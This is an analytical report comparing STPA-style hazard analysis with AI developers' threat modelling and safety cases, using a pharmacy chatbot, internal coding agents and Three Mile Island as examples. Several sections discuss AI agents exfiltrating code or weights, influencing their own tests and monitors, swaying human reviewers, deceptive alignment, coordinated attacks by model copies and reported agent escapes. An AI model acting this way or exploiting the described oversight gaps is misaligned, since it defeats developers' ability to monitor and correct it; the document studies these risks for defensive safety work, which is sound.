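The team also looks for scenarios in which a controller gives the right command but it has no effect. For example, the assistant hands a question over to the pharmacist at once and the pharmacist answers within ten minutes, but the reply is sent as a text message to a landline and never arrives.

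To cover malicious use, Leveson and Thomas also ask at this step how an adversary could fake, alter, block or read the commands and feedback. The man who posed as his former wife would appear here as an adversary who gives false feedback about who is calling.

### Where judgement enters

Management, regulators or customers may name the losses. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing everyone with a stake in the system, asking what they value, and turning each answer into a loss. The pharmacy's managers might list only injury and loss of privacy. A patients' group might add the loss of any chance to talk to a person, which would lead to different hazards and bring the lonely widower into the analysis. The later steps look for hazards that lead to the named losses, so they can miss hazards that lead only to an unnamed one. Leveson and Thomas tell teams to record the losses they deliberately exclude,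 but that record can't include losses the team never thought of.

The team also chooses where to draw the system's boundary. The usual advice is to include whatever the designers have some control over. If the pharmacy chain works alone, the supplier's release process is outside the system, and the team has to treat a new model as an event it can't control. If the supplier takes part, the team can ask it to change how it releases models. The example also leaves out the doctor. A team that included one as a controller would be more likely to notice that the assistant can quote an out-of-date dose.

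Deciding how broadly to define a controller takes practice. Instructors at Google found teaching the right level of abstraction "a major challenge" in a two-day workshop. Leveson and Thomas are less concerned about some other errors. They say a team that mistakes a command for feedback will usually find the same scenarios in the next step, when it considers missing or late feedback.

STPA has no criterion for when an analysis is complete, so teams will often stop when their budget runs out. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selected training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over roughly four months, about 50 hours of work in total. They called the result accurate but "not exhaustive". Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of constructing scenarios,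 partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers check for gaps.

### Whether two teams would agree

Two competent teams could produce different analyses of the same pharmacy because the method involves so many choices. Carlucci and colleagues concede that, for their own work on coding agents, other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods of this kind, which are designed to make judgements auditable but cannot eliminate them.

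The reply has some force. Every loss scenario in an STPA traces back to a hazard and a loss, either through an unsafe control action or through a sound command that nobody carried out properly. A critic can therefore point to the step they disagree with, which makes an STPA much easier to challenge than a bare list of dangers that a committee has approved. In the pharmacy example, a reviewer could object that the table has no row for the doctor, or that "not applicable" is wrong because handing over a question can take several minutes at busy times.

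A judgement that can be checked may still be unreliable, and somebody has to check it. If one team finds the methotrexate scenario and another does not, a patient's safety depends on which team the chain hired. Carlucci and colleagues do not measure how large such differences are. The Geneva researchers who applied FMEA to patient summaries did measure agreement between their reviewers, but labelling failures in a finished text is easier than deciding what belongs in a control structure. Researchers could test STPA directly and fairly simply by giving several teams the same documents and comparing the hazards they find.

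### What STPA has found in practice

Much of the encouraging evidence comes from Google, which piloted STPA on the reliability of its services. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recounts the result from a 2021 publication by Falzone and Thomas. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took about five months of one engineer's labour, a small effort compared with the disruption of four major incidents.

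But the estimate was made in hindsight. People who know how a system broke can more easily see which findings would have mattered, and a team working beforehand would have had to persuade someone to fix those defects among all the others. Google's engineers have since reported in the USENIX article that an analysis takes weeks of engineering time and that they have found hundreds of scenarios before any caused an outage. They do not say how many were serious or how many an ordinary design review would have caught.

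Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that in every comparison with fault trees, HAZOP and a variant of FMEA, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older method found and many more, in much less time. They add that in some cases there had been an accident the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. Such a blind test would be excellent evidence, but Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method, and they support the claim only by referring readers to talks at STPA workshops.

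Other comparisons are less favorable to STPA. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to the software behind train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. STPA yielded more distinct software safety requirements than either other method, but it took longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

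The extra time contradicts the claim that STPA is cheaper, though practised analysts might be quicker. STPA may also produce more requirements without making the train door proportionately safer, because a team can turn every unsafe control action into a requirement by inverting it.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues ran an FMEA on a forward collision avoidance system that they had already analysed with STPA (*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*). The two methods gave similar results. The comparison covers only one system, and a team that already has an STPA of it may do a better FMEA than usual. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA always finds many more scenarios.

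Studies of aviation and other software-heavy systems also support STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe earlier work by Leveson and others that compared STPA with the aviation industry's recommended assessment process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the industry process had omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function of a system could fail.

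STPA probably does help analysts find problems with software and human operators that a parts-based method would miss, but the size of this advantage is uncertain. None of these comparisons establishes how many hazards the system really had, so none can show what share of them any method found. The comparisons also concern brakes, doors and collision warnings, whose purpose everyone involved could agree on.

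### STECA, FRAM and CAST

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is for an early stage, when there may be little to analyse except a description of how a system is supposed to operate. Analysts check whether each control loop in the description is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate. They treat gaps in the description as findings. For example, if the pharmacy's original proposal included the line "the chain will monitor the quality of advice" but not who would do it or what they would look at, a STECA team would record a missing controller and missing feedback.

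Carlucci and colleagues describe the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) as a way to examine how danger can emerge gradually from ordinary practice without any discrete failure of control. A FRAM analyst maps the functions that people and machines perform and asks how variation in one affects the others. For example, a pharmacist may read a patient's whole conversation with the assistant when she has time, but only the last message when she is busy, which is reasonable for most questions. Patients sometimes mention the important symptom early and then ask about something else. Each habit is usually harmless, but when they coincide, the pharmacist answers the wrong question.

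Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) applies STPA's theory to an accident that has already happened. In the methotrexate case, CAST investigators would ask why the controls around the assistant and the patient were ineffective, including why the supplier's notice of a new version gave the chain no reason to test the assistant again. An ordinary investigation might stop at the assistant's reply, or at the patient who misread her label.

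## What system-level hazard analysis has found in frontier AI

Researchers have tried STPA and related methods on AI systems since at least 2023, and in 2025 and 2026 some applied them to the coding and research agents that frontier developers use in-house. They found weaknesses that testing the model alone would not show, such as slow shutdown decisions and duties not assigned to a named person. But they worked mostly from published documents, so it is unclear how many of these weaknesses exist in any real company.

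### Image generators, insulin and sepsis

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image model. Four of the six authors worked at Google Research. The study covered three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other models, and its use by artists. The team interviewed eight people who had built, tested or released such models and held workshops with 15 artists. The lead author then spent 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each stage.

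Both methods turned up social and ethical problems, although engineers designed neither for that purpose. The study can't show which method is better, because one person led all six analyses and could apply lessons from one to the next, and because the researchers did not carry out either method in full.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems: software that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin doser, and text-to-image tools for drawing storyboards. They had unusually good access to some of the developers. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months.

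One hazard identified in the analysis of a sepsis model was a doctor misdiagnosing a baby. Even if the model did well in an accuracy audit, a doctor could still misread an alert or trust it too much. Control also depended on hospital policy. If the hospital only offers the alerts, the doctor is in charge, but if it requires doctors to act on them, the software is in effect directing the doctor.

They also describe a kind of scenario they consider unique to AI, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system can do before anyone adjusts its safeguards. The pharmacy's new model version, which stopped passing overdoses to the pharmacist, would be an example.

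The lead author checked the hazards with experts and against published research. This makes them more plausible, but finding a hazard that is already in the literature adds little. Rismani and colleagues also had trouble defining the system boundary for the image generator. "Use of the demo" was too vague to analyse, so they narrowed it to making and publishing one particular output.

### Agents inside an AI company

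Mylius studied a scenario in which a company has an AI agent that plans and runs research experiments, reads and writes files in a code repository, and browses the web. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, and the danger is that the agent sends the company's secret code to outsiders. The scenario comes from a trial safety case on AI control by Korbak and colleagues.

Mylius listed six losses, all to the company: stolen intellectual property, lost research productivity, reputational damage, financial loss, legal violations, and damage to its ability to operate. Mylius took the eighteen hazards from an existing threat model and pursued only one, the agent sending sensitive data outside. The four hazards printed in the paper all begin with something the agent does. The STPA therefore found causes for a hazard that had already been chosen, and could not have shown whether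 the threat model had left out others.

Mylius then worked through four unsafe control actions, chosen to give a variety of causes:

| What goes wrong | Causes | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Staff shut the agent down too late | The research is urgent, security staff cannot overrule research managers, and everyone hopes that closer monitoring will be enough | Organisational and operational |
| A reset of the agent's memory fails | A software bug, too little testing, and no check that the reset worked | Technical |
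| A human reviewer approves harmful work | The designers assumed that the agent could not influence the reviewer, and nobody checks the reviewer's decisions | Human |
| The agent keeps information between tasks | Its file access is broader than its tasks require | Technical |

The late shutdown best shows the method's value. Staff detect the attempted theft in this scenario, so a test of the company's monitoring could go perfectly without revealing the problem. Mylius suggests that developers use STPA to check the coverage of safety cases, but does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. Korbak and colleagues did not mean their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is a fairly easy test of the method.

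Carlucci and colleagues analysed coding agents at a generic developer, which they reconstructed from safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports, research on AI control and the law. They assumed that the developer already had security for its model, automated monitoring, human review of code, some sandboxing and a way to report incidents, then asked what could still go wrong. They wrote their own hazards:

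- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- The company adopts the agent's work without an effective independent check.
- Software alone filters the warnings before they reach a person.
- The safeguards do not match what the model can do.
- Staff give the agent a task beyond the range that the company has validated.
- The agent works faster than its overseers can notice a problem and step in.
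- The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to judge it.
- Other systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state.

These differ from the items on the developers' lists because none needs a disloyal agent or a malicious user, and only the mismatch between safeguards and abilities looks much like a capability threshold.

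The losses are less of a departure. Like Mylius, Carlucci and colleagues list six, all from the developer's point of view, including stolen ideas, lost revenue and loss of human control over the company's own code. They treat deaths, and loss of control over the planet or its critical infrastructure, as losses for society, which is outside the boundary they drew. They kept the two levels separate because mixing them would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. Still, listing only the company's losses is odd in methods that people recommend as a remedy for developer-chosen dangers, since a danger to the public that causes the company no loss could easily be left out.

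The STPA has three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineer and the agent. Together they give seven kinds of command, and the analysis lists 22 unsafe control actions for these commands. In one, the safety and security team stops an agent only after it has done harm. This could happen because someone noticed the problem in time but had to wait for approval, or because the warning reached the team late.

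A language model generated about 250 scenarios to explain these failures, which Carlucci and colleagues say they verified. A separate instance of the model grouped them into 35 general types:

| Where control breaks down | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The controller has accurate information but decides badly | 10 | Everyone assumes that somebody else is dealing with the problem |
| The information is missing, late or misleading | 9 | Staff miss a real warning among routine alerts |
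| The command does not get through properly | 7 | A stop command goes to the wrong agent |
| The command gets through but does not have the intended result | 9 | Other systems have already taken up the harmful change |

Defenders of STPA say that readers can inspect its judgements. That is true of this table, and some of its judgements look wrong. The column for commands of the wrong duration is blank for all seven commands, although a temporary limit on an agent's permissions could plainly end too early. The table also links stopping an agent that is working normally to the hazard of giving the agent a task beyond its validated range, and it's hard to see how one leads to the other. These slips don't affect the finding about slow shutdowns, but a company that relied on the table would want a second team to check it.

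### Duties that nobody is named as holding

For their STECA, Carlucci and colleagues needed a description of how a frontier developer is supposed to run its internal agents. No developer publishes one, so they assembled it from safety frameworks, risk reports, system cards, and California and EU legal requirements. They then made a 21-row table of who or what controls each part of the operation, with fifteen controllers: five AI monitors or reviewers, four pieces of infrastructure, and six people or teams.

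The table yielded about 50 findings of missing or inconsistent detail. The public record is fairly thorough on monitoring and access controls, and much thinner on who sets the rules and coordinates the work. Four duties have no named holder:

- maintaining the policy on what the agent may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and preparing the summaries that California requires;
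- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

In four other cases, including sandboxing and access control, the documents describe what enforces the rules but not who writes the rules. Code reviewers look at individual changes, so nobody may notice how much fifty small exceptions have loosened the rules.

Carlucci and colleagues also report that one role has authority to expand a model's use before an audit is complete, while nobody has matching authority to cut it back. This finding is shakier because, in another row of their table, an executive safety officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, which sounds like the authority they report as missing.

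The paper describes all of these only as gaps in the published record, because each duty may have a competent owner whose role the company has never mentioned. The developer is also a composite, so a real company might have fewer or different gaps. In a second pass, the researchers compared the requirements with outside evidence such as research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts. They planned to mark each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, but the paper doesn't report how many fell into each category.

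The findings are useful mainly as questions for developers. A developer could answer several of them in an afternoon by publishing which role holds each duty. If its staff couldn't agree on who holds a duty, that would confirm a real gap in responsibility.

### Safeguards that wear down

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to look for harm that could build up while everyone does a reasonable job. They modelled six activities and found four patterns. The activities were a developer using the agent, the agent writing code, staff and software checking the code before adopting it, monitoring, providing computers, and setting policies.

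In the first, several safeguards weaken together. Staff grant exceptions to get work done, remove alerts that never catch anything, and keep the same review rules as the number of code changes grows. Each decision makes sense, but they all result from the same pressures, so a company that thinks it has several independent safeguards may have several that are weak in the same places.

A new model can cause the same trouble overnight, because staff adjusted the monitoring to how the old one behaved. Another problem develops over months, as the agent's code, tests and documentation, including whatever mistakes it tends to make, become the standard by which people judge its later work.

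The last pattern concerns the explanation an agent attaches to its code. A reviewer who reads that the agent removed a redundant check is likely to look at the code with that explanation in mind, and may confirm it without judging the change independently. Carlucci and colleagues think this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

They dropped two further patterns, one because the safeguards they had assumed made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem. It's reassuring that they reported this, since it suggests they did not keep everything the method produced.

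FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but this analysis used documents about how they are supposed to work. The method also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to analysing an agent that deliberately works against its safeguards. And it treats technology as predictable, an assumption the researchers had to set aside for the agent.

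A developer could check most of these patterns with records it probably already has. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from an alert to an intervention, the number of code changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. To test the effect of explanations, the developer could show half of the reviewers the agent's explanation along with the code and the other half only the code, then compare how many planted faults each group finds.

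### Narrower agents and tools for analysts

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler case, an agent whose one job is to resolve calendar clashes by listing events, changing them and sending emails. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, with no attacker involved, reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues.

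Researchers used an adapted form of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to list losses, such as a leak of private information, and derived requirements from them. They turned two of these requirements into rules that software outside the AI agent could enforce. One rule keeps the details of an event from anyone who is not attending it. The other requires an email to every attendee after the event changes.

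Doshi and colleagues then described the agent and its rules in Alloy, a language precise enough for a program to search for violations. The search quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. Under the rules, the agent could still reschedule events and tell people. The search covered only sequences of limited length in a simplified model of the agent. It also relied on correct labels, because the rule doesn't apply to a private appointment that isn't marked as private. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

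This is preliminary, but "keep event details from non-attendees" is a much better requirement than "reviewers must be vigilant", because a company can test whether it is met. Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a single-purpose agent because they think it is difficult to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled a table of prompts, somewhat like HAZOP's guide words, to help analysts find loss scenarios in the more open-ended cases. For example, an analyst might ask whether an AI system processes information much faster than the person overseeing it, or is so valuable that its owner has come to depend on it.

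The prompts cover a person overseeing one system that contains AI in everyday operation. They leave out groups of interacting agents, systems that improve themselves, and the managers and regulators above the person in charge. Barrett and colleagues tried the table on a fictional intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They did not compare it with other methods, and they say they know of no hazard analysis that is guaranteed to find every hazard.

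Analysts increasingly use language models to speed up hazard analysis, as Carlucci and colleagues did, but these tools can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool and the people and software around it. The hazards include unlogged calls to the model, instructions that change between runs, and reports released with unresolved errors. A human analyst could also release a flawed report, but a tool can produce many more before anyone notices.

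### How much the findings prove

The published STPA, STECA and FRAM analyses of frontier developers' agents are desk studies. Neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues had access to a real deployment, and neither study gives a count of hazards that a developer later confirmed. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed the hazards they identified, and they declined to rank them because they had no data on how often things go wrong.

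Neither study had a control group. Carlucci and colleagues say that analyzing the model alone would not have produced their findings. This is true but almost guaranteed, since no test of a model can reveal who is allowed to shut it down. A harder comparison would be between their findings and those of a good security review, or of an experienced engineering manager who has seen a team start ignoring its alerts.

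Several of the 35 scenario types, such as overtrust in automation and slow approval, are standard topics in the study of accidents in other industries. A language model could have produced them from its training without using the control structure much. They may still be serious problems at an AI company, but they would fit almost any organisation, so listing them is weak evidence that the analysts discovered something about this one.

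The studies are not fully independent either. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both Barrett and colleagues' study and Carlucci and colleagues' study, and both teams thank Mylius for advice. When the teams agree, it may be partly because they learned the method from each other.

The agents' escapes during testing in July 2026 are at most weak confirmation of the findings Carlucci and colleagues published in June. Their analysis covered everyday coding work, not dangerous-capability tests, and a hazard as broad as slow oversight would fit many accidents.

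These studies show that outsiders can apply the methods to a frontier developer using public information, and that the results are specific enough for an insider to check. That is a good reason for a developer to try one of the methods. But the studies provide little evidence about whether STPA would find more than a different method used by the same people for the same amount of time.

### What a fair comparison would need

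Mylius proposes a pilot in which a developer picks a threat model, assigns one or two people to do an STPA of it, and compares their findings with those it already had. The developer would also track the cost. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks.

This would help a company decide whether the exercise was worth the money, but it would favour STPA, because two capable people who spend extra months thinking about a system will probably find something new whatever method they use.

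A fair trial would give every team the same description of a real deployment, the same access to staff and the same number of hours. A developer could recruit twelve teams of two people and assign them at random: four would write threat models in the company's usual way, four would do an STPA, and four would do a HAZOP. At 100 hours per person, the trial would take 2,400 hours, a little over a year of one person's work. Each method needs several teams because, with only one, nobody could tell whether a better result came from the method or the team.

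People who know the deployment would then judge the findings without knowing which method produced them. Someone would first have to rewrite the findings in a common format, since a table of unsafe control actions is easy to recognise. The judges would merge duplicates and check whether each weakness exists, whether the company knew about it, and how much harm it could do. Without merging, the count would favour whichever method splits its findings most finely. Carlucci and colleagues' 250 scenarios, for example, reduced to 35 types. The judges should also count false alarms, because an engineer has to spend time ruling each one out.

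The developer could also use its private records of incidents and near misses. It would give the teams a description of the deployment as it stood a year earlier, then check which teams had identified the weaknesses behind the incidents and near misses that followed. The judges would have to decide beforehand how specific a match must be. They should accept "a weekend shutdown needs approval from a manager who is off duty", for example, but not "oversight may be too slow".

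Each team should do the exercise twice, on different deployments. In one round, the organisers would name a danger, such as theft of secret code, and the team would look for its causes. In the other, the team would get only the description and a list of losses written by someone outside the company. STPA might be excellent at finding causes but no better than threat modelling at finding new dangers.

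Developers may hesitate to show outsiders a list of their weaknesses. Carlucci and colleagues suggest an arrangement for operational data that would also work here, in which an auditor sees the details in confidence and the public sees only the totals.

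## Whether threat modelling is itself a top-down hazard analysis

A developer could object to a trial that compares threat modelling with STPA on the grounds that they are the same kind of exercise. Threat modellers start with an unwanted outcome, such as a deliberately caused pandemic, and work back to the capabilities that would make it possible. Safety engineers call this working top-down, and they do the same when they draw a fault tree or carry out an STPA.

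### What the two have in common

Fault tree analysts have to choose a top event, and STPA teams have to choose which losses to consider, so both can leave something out. The pharmacy's managers, for example, might not list a patient losing the chance to talk to a person. So it isn't obvious why the pharmacy's list of losses should count as the start of a hazard analysis when OpenAI's list of catastrophes does not.

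Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe a procedure for AI developers that looks a lot like hazard analysis. They modelled its six steps on traditional methods such as FMEA, although it starts from outcomes, as a fault tree does:

1. Describe everything the developer wants to deploy, and where. This includes the AI models, ordinary software and people, such as the contractors who review flagged outputs.
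2. Break the claim "this will not cause a catastrophe" into specific outcomes that must not happen. One is that a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leave the company's servers.
3. Justify any assumptions about the setting, for example that customers will follow the terms of service.
4. Divide the whole into smaller subsystems, such as one AI agent and the software that monitors it.
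5. Argue that no subsystem is likely to bring about one of the outcomes by itself.
6. Argue the same for subsystems acting together.

Developers can break an outcome down through several levels. For instance, the claim that all the weights stay on the company's servers covers both theft by outsiders and a model sending out its own weights. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which Clymer also co-wrote, similarly divides broad claims into testable ones, guided by threat modelling.

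The step on interactions reveals dangers that a list of capabilities would probably miss. Many copies of a model might attack at once, before their overseers could respond to any of them. AI systems that run hospitals or electricity grids might threaten to stop working. A prompt that makes one copy misbehave might spread to others like a computer virus. Clymer and colleagues say their list of such strategies is not comprehensive, but they found these by thinking about a whole deployment, as safety engineers ask people to do.

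### What the York researchers criticise

Feakins and colleagues think threat models "appear to be analogous" to what ISO/IEC call hazardous events, and they criticise this work mostly on other grounds. Their main complaint is that Clymer's and Buhl's papers justify it by citing the record of safety cases in other industries, which is relevant only if AI researchers also adopt the techniques behind that record. Without those techniques, an AI safety case shares little more than the name with a nuclear one, so the nuclear industry's experience is no evidence for it.

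Feakins and colleagues give several examples of safety engineering techniques that changed when they were applied to AI. Clymer and colleagues suggest turning parts of a safety case into hard standards, whereas engineers value safety cases partly because each one can be adapted to its setting and revised. Clymer and colleagues also want reviewers to read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant to replace safety cases. Another example is a template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. It bases the claim that the model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on test results, without explaining why the results support the claim.

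The York researchers' objection to timing matters more for finding hazards. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the bird-strike test is one check among many. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because nobody has found anything wrong with it. A full safety case would also cover earlier decisions, such as whether to filter weapons research out of the training data or adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues also dispute a suggestion by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weaker models. They think a more capable model needs a safer organisation around it.

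Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions, though they think developers could adapt the framework to training decisions. They also want auditors to keep checking a safety case after release and to withdraw approval if it stops holding. The criticism is therefore fairer about the period before release than the period after it.

Feakins and colleagues recommend replacing a one-off argument with a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and who is dealing with it. They show how an entry on weapons knowledge might develop. A model acquires this knowledge from training data, and the developer can't remove all of it, so the developer trains the model on human ratings of its answers to make it refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds another kind. Finally, a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including the risk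 that training on human ratings has made the model more sycophantic. A capability threshold for weapons would not reveal that side effect.

Their own worked safety argument departs less from the developers' approach. Its top-level claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They place two hazardous events under that claim, CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. They argue that controls during development, deployment and later use keep each one in check. Both dangers come from the usual list, and by limiting the claim to "catastrophic" impact, they keep the kind of cutoff they question elsewhere in the paper.

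They call these "two of many" hazardous events, and an illustration of how to lay out an argument does not need a full list. Still, the paper stresses the need for hazard identification but shows none being done, which is awkward. The labels are also loose, because under ISO/IEC's definitions a capability is a hazard, not an event. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies a model's CBRN capabilities as the hazard and the release of a weapon as the event, which fits those definitions better.

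### Where the resemblance ends

A fault tree depends on a good description of the system. Clymer and colleagues ask for one, but developers' frameworks mostly lack it. In a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, Meta acknowledges that the route to a catastrophe is often extremely complex and involves many things besides the model. Its threat scenarios describe only "an essential part" of the route. If tests suggest that a model could enable a scenario, Meta does more threat modelling further along the route. This saves work, but Meta examines much of the surrounding system only after such a test result.

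A threat model also tends to be a single story, such as a novice using a chatbot to make a known pathogen. Readers can judge whether the story is plausible, but they can't tell from it which others the staff considered. A fault tree branches, so a reviewer can ask of any event on it what else would be enough to cause it.

A bow-tie diagram can still omit causes that lie outside the AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example of a bow-tie for people losing control of a powerful AI agent. The causes on its left side are new abilities that emerge unexpectedly, rapid self-improvement, and deceptive alignment. All three are about the AI, so the diagram leaves out causes such as a company granting an agent more and more permissions because each request seems reasonable.

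Neither threat modelling nor STPA has a firm rule for when to stop, so this doesn't distinguish them. A HAZOP team at least knows when it has applied every guide word to every flow. Clymer and colleagues admit that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy for causing harm, so they suggest arguing that it is about as good at finding strategies as the users and AI systems it is meant to anticipate. That argument is reasonable when the danger comes from an opponent, but it doesn't help with accidents, such as one caused by an overnight database copy, because they involve no strategy for the red team to find.

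Threat modellers may not look for accidents. Chin prefers the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" implies that somebody is making the threat. Meta defines threat modelling as working out how different "threat actors" could use AI to produce particular outcomes. Threat models of loss of control also have an actor, the AI itself. Someone who starts from an actor is unlikely to identify an accident like that of the patient who took methotrexate three days in a row and received an accurate answer.

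Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) add in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that assessors who want to complete a safety case may be tempted to choose a convenient setting, narrower than the one in which people will use the model. The safety case then omits risks outside that setting. Hazard analysts can make the same mistake when they draw a system's boundary. They can also start with a narrow list of hazards, as Mylius did by taking his from an existing threat model.

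### What an unlisted cause does to the total

Suppose a developer wants to know how likely a model's weights are to leave its servers in the next year. Its staff list three possible causes and estimate the probability of each, but they overlook a backup program that copies the weights to a supplier's unprotected storage.

| Cause | Probability per year | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals break in and steal the weights | 0.001 | Yes |
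| An employee copies them | 0.002 | Yes |
| The model sends them out | 0.002 | Yes |
| The backup program sends them out | 0.02 | No |

Clymer and colleagues give a rule for combining causes when any one of them is enough:

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A, given not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

If the causes are independent, the listed ones give a probability of 1 − 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.998, or about 0.005 (1 in 200). Adding the backup program gives the true probability, 1 − 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.998 × 0.98, or about 0.025 (1 in 40), which is five times the developer's estimate.

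If the developer had promised to keep the risk below 1 in 100, it would think it had easily met the promise. Suppose it then spent a year halving all three of the risks it knew about. Its estimate would fall by half, but the real risk would fall by only a tenth. Although the staff found three of the four causes, those three account for only a fifth of the risk. Measuring their probabilities more accurately wouldn't reveal the fourth cause.

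People trying to list the likeliest causes may think of those first and miss only rare ones. But developers choose which dangers to consider mainly by how bad the outcome would be, so they can easily miss a common but undramatic cause. Nuclear regulators made a similar choice, and the results are well documented.

### Large pipe breaks and Three Mile Island

American regulators, since 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), long judged reactors against a selected set of "design-basis accidents" that a plant had to be able to survive. The best known was a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. The set also included small breaks, at least formally. As NRC staff explained in a later paper, the rule on emergency cooling requires companies to analyse breaks of many sizes, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe.

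The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) approached the question through probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. An event tree starts from one thing going wrong and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. The study put the frequency of a large break at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, a figure the NRC's *Issue 141* uses. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would expect one large break a century. Smaller breaks were more frequent and, in the study's results, contributed more to the risk of a meltdown.

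In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped through it, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency supply. Engineers call this a small break. The President's Commission that investigated the accident traced part of the trouble to the natural question of what the worst possible equipment failure would be. In *Attitudes and Practices*, the commission described a "preoccupation" with large breaks, and a belief that if plants could control those, nobody had to worry about analysing "less important" accidents.

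The belief was wrong because a small break can develop slowly and leave the operators to deal with it, whereas a large one happens so fast that the equipment has to respond automatically. Analysing large breaks therefore gave little idea of whether the operators could cope with a small one.

The physical effects differed as well. During licensing, the plant's owner had said, and the NRC had agreed, that hydrogen would not build up significantly for weeks after a large break. At Three Mile Island, the damaged reactor produced enough hydrogen in the first ten hours to ignite, and the burn raised the pressure inside the containment building by 28 pounds per square inch.

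*Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, written by a member of the commission, points out that people had already analysed and predicted an accident of this type. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review of eight investigations by Congress's audit office, reports that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important, given its approach to licensing and design.

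A longer list would not have been enough, because the rule and the 1975 study already included the small break. People had learned from the chosen accidents where to direct their attention. Frontier developers run a similar risk if they assume that safeguards built for the worst dangers will also prevent lesser ones. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop a coding agent from deleting a hospital's appointments. The comparison has limits, because nuclear regulators had detailed plans of a machine with one purpose, though selecting accidents by severity misled them even with those plans.

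### Attempts to make the search systematic

Some AI researchers have tried to give threat modelling the structure it lacks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers identify risks from published research and open-ended red teaming, then break each into measurable steps between the model and the harm. Developers would also document the scenarios they identified, their methods and the experts they involved. This would make the scenarios easier to check, but which ones developers identified would still depend on what researchers had written about or testers had happened to find.

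Wisakanto and colleagues, of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, change how assessors search for hazards. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the approach used in the 1975 reactor study, which traces how accidents could unfold and estimates their likelihood and severity. Assessors work through a classification of an AI system's "aspects": what it can do, what it knows about, what it has access to, and which parts of life it could affect. They consider how these aspects combine and what could go wrong if the system is good or bad at something.

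If an AI agent that can send email writes very well, a criminal could use it to defraud thousands of people. The same agent could also send a patient's test results to a stranger if it is careless with addresses. Developers' threat models mostly cover harms that depend on the agent's skill, so the method improves on them by requiring analysts to consider carelessness as well.

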